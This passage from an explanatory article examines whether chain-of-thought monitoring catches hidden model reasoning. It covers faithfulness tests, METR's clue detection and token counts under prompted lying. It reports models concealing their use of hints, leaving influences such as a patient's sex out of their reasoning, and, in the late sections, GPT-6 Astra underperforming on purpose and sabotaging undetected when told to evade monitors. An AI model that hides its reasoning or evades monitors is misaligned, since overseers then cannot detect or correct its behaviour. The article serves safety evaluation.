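Suppose a model always makes the right diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value, and half the time when it doesn't. *R* is then (1 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.5. If 10% of the correct CoTs use the value as a reason, the score is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which is a clear failure. If 50% do, the score is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

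That perfect score could be too high, because the model may have relied on the laboratory value whenever it was available, even in the half of cases where other evidence would have been enough. Since *R* is only a minimum, a high score doesn't show that CoTs are complete, though a low score is good evidence that they leave something out. A model that named every detail as a reason would also get a perfect score.

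#### The diagnosis task

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 details about each patient. The researchers sampled at least 1,000 CoTs in the comparisons they used for scoring and ignored effects smaller than 8 percentage points. A second model judged whether each CoT used a detail as a reason. Repeating a detail didn't count as using it, since the models often began by copying out all the patient's details.

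The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that had a necessary CoT, but the CoTs almost never gave it as a reason, so its score was close to zero. The other detail, whether there was a query about the patient's use of the hormone thyroxine, also scored close to zero.

The model might have used these details only at the very end, in a single forward pass, as in the earlier example of a patient's age. To test this, Bürger and colleagues generated CoTs without the detail and found where the answer settled. They then put the detail back into the prompt but kept the model's internal record of the CoT unchanged, so the detail could affect the answer only in the final step. This produced about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence must therefore have come earlier, during the necessary reasoning, so these failures are at level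 2 or above. The test used only 13 patient records for sex and 14 for thyroxine.

The omission may be innocent. Normal laboratory values might differ for men and women, and a model could apply the right range without mentioning why, as a doctor might. But a monitor looking for the influence of sex would miss it, whether that influence was appropriate or an unwanted bias.

Bürger and colleagues tested models with at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks, so their results don't show how often a larger model would leave a harmful motive out of its reasoning.

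They hypothesize that monitoring will work at level 3.*m* if *m* is large enough, because the model then has to spend many steps in a row on what the monitor is meant to detect. The hypothesis assumes that nobody has trained the model directly against a monitor, that the model has little control over what its CoT contains, and that people can read the text. They think the complex hints probably reached this level. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, because decoding a complex hint takes several steps about the hint, whereas a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without the model writing about it. Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis by varying *m*, so the value at which monitoring becomes reliable is unknown.

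### When an incomplete CoT is still informative

METR took a more practical approach and tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue even when the CoT was incomplete. Its researchers wrote 131 clues, ranging from very easy to hard, and attached them to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so the model was unlikely to guess them by luck.

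They used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted a CoT that showed every major step of working it out. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, get 16, add 7 and answer 23. This CoT meets the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, but fails the strict one because it is wrong about where the calculation came from.

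Models often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 responses for which the clue was too hard to use without a CoT, and those three may have been genuine solutions. The relaxed standard is often enough for a monitor, because an unexplained calculation that leads to the answer is suspicious in itself.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each problem and response, but not the original prompt, and judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the responses where no clue had been given. It detected about 99% even with the easiest clues, which CoTs often failed to mention. A CoT that lacks a real solution to a hard problem can reveal that the model used a clue, even if it never mentions one.

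A false alarm rate of 3.8% may be too high for routine monitoring, since misbehavior is rare. If one response in 1,000 involved misbehavior, a monitor as accurate as METR's that read 100,000 responses would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and raise about 3,800 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 39 would be genuine. Developers could still use such a monitor to choose responses for closer review.

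The experiment also made detection easier than usual. METR insistently prompted models to use the clues, which could have left unusual traces in the text. The problems without clues were easier, so o3 might have detected difficulty instead of clue use.

METR doesn't expect the same success with simple influences. It warns that a CoT may not show that a model took a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé. Bürger and colleagues later found something very similar for a patient's sex. A monitor is much more likely to spot a borrowed answer to a mathematics problem than a small influence on a judgment the model had to make anyway.

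Developers may be able to make an easy kind of misbehavior harder. METR notes that a model might be able to lie in a single forward pass, but if someone questions two copies separately, the copies have to give matching lies. That takes more planning, which is more likely to appear in the model's written reasoning.

### Measuring effort instead of imposing it

Researchers can measure how much effort a task seems to take instead of imposing a load. Studies of lying in people have often used response time as the measure. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues as evidence that lying takes longer than telling the truth. A liar has to think of the truth, suppress it and come up with something else, while watching whether the other person believes the lie.

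A slow answer may also come from an honest person trying to remember something, and a liar who has rehearsed may answer quickly. Comparing lies with truths works best when people answer the same questions once truthfully and once falsely, which an interrogator usually can't arrange.

Morales and colleagues made this comparison with three language models. Each model answered 210 multiple-choice questions as a truth-teller, a liar and someone who didn't care whether the answer was true. The researchers counted the tokens in each chain of thought. Some companies report this count even when they keep the text private. The researchers expected the liar to use the most tokens and the indifferent speaker the fewest, since someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out.

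| Model | Liar's tokens compared with truth-teller's | Indifferent speaker's tokens compared with truth-teller's | Indifferent speaker's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 76% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 times | 4.0 times | 41% |

The comparisons for Gemma leave out responses with no CoT. Gemma skipped the CoT in 28% of its answers as a truth-teller and 6% as a liar, so the role also affected whether it wrote a CoT at all.

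All three models used more tokens as liars, as predicted, but they also used more when they were supposed to be indifferent, which contradicts the other half of the prediction. GPT-OSS-120B is the most informative case. As an indifferent speaker, it used about twice as many tokens as it did as a truth-teller but still answered correctly 76% of the time, so the extra tokens can't have come mainly from producing falsehoods.

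Playing an unusual role may simply take more text. In some CoTs, the model considered what the role required, or whether the instruction was a test of its safety training. The indifferent speaker also had conflicting instructions, since they included thinking carefully about each question. A liar had three wrong answers to choose from, while a truth-teller had only one right answer, and in some CoTs the model compared the wrong answers before picking one.

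Morales and colleagues compared average CoT lengths for lies and truthful answers to the same questions. They didn't test whether a token count could identify a single lie, and a monitor would rarely have a truthful answer to the same question for comparison. A long CoT could just as well mean that the question was hard. The paper mentions another study in which CoTs were longer when models misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive, so token counts may be worth studying further. For now, they are better suited to choosing which responses to examine than to deciding whether a model lied.

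### What a developer could conclude from a load test

A developer might want to know whether a monitor would catch a model deliberately inserting a security flaw into a program. The load test then has to cover whether the model needs a CoT to plan the flaw. Testing only whether it needs one for programming isn't enough, because the model might need a CoT to write the program but be able to plan the flaw without one.

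*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If the safety case relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the developer has to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought.

If the model often succeeds with a CoT and almost never without one, the developer can conclude that this version of the model has to write out some of its work on this kind of task. This doesn't show that a monitor would recognize the work as harmful, so the developer also has to run the monitor on examples of the misbehavior and count how many it misses.

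Developers should report no-CoT accuracy separately, because it is the figure that matters most and it can't be read from the difference between the two accuracies. A model that succeeds at a harmful task 60% of the time with a CoT and 2% without has a necessity of 0.58. A model that succeeds 98% of the time with a CoT and 40% without has the same necessity, though it could do the task without a CoT far more often.

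Even showing that a model almost never succeeds without a chain of thought (CoT) takes many attempts. A model that fails all 300 attempts could still have a success rate of about 1%, or about 1,000 successes in 100,000 attempts. The test should also give the model every advantage short of a CoT, such as filler tokens or a repeated problem, since these sometimes raise no-CoT accuracy. Otherwise the developer may underestimate what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

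If a model can do a harmful task accurately without a CoT, an innocent-looking CoT is weak evidence that it isn't doing that task. Reading the CoT may still catch misbehavior, because many models write out reasoning they don't need, but the developer needs other safeguards.

Other kinds of load give less direct evidence of whether a model needs its written reasoning. Errors in that reasoning spread more on tasks the model finds hard, which suggests that the text can matter more there, but a model that follows an altered step might still manage without the text. A drop in performance caused by a second task is even less direct evidence, since the model still has its CoT.

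#### How long the result lasts

A result for one version of a model may not hold after further training. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to several versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the model at different stages of training. After training on worked examples, the model followed 19% of the hints and concealed 43% of those cases, after a correction for chance. After the next stage, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed only 15% but concealed 57%. The model had become better at resisting hints and less open about using them. (This is one model family on one set of questions.)

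Training a model to write shorter CoTs could have a similar effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* warns that a short CoT may keep what the model needs for the task but leave out what a monitor needs. In the same experiments, further training restored much of the lost monitorability.

Results can become outdated within months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their CoTs as reassuring for safety. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its CoT better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, but it was less likely to violate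 safety and security restrictions overall.

OpenAI suggested that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But more tasks fall into that group as models become able to do more without a CoT. If a test showed that GPT-5.5 needed a CoT for a task, that result may already be wrong for Astra, whose estimated no-CoT time horizon is several times longer. In November, OpenAI concluded from its research on what models can do without a CoT and how well they can control it that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

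In May 2026, UK AISI judged in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing oversight methods still largely worked but depended on properties future systems might not have. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden internal states would replace those that reason in text. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected.

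Developers should repeat the load test for each new model, and after any training that could change how it reasons. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because companies often keep the full chains of thought private. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five disclosures for developers, starting with giving qualified third parties access to the full chains of thought and details of the model's architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each made some of these disclosures, but none has made all five.

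An outside tester could learn from the architecture whether a model has ways to reason without text, but not how much the model can do with them. To measure that, the tester would also need to be able to turn the chain of thought off and run the harmful task.
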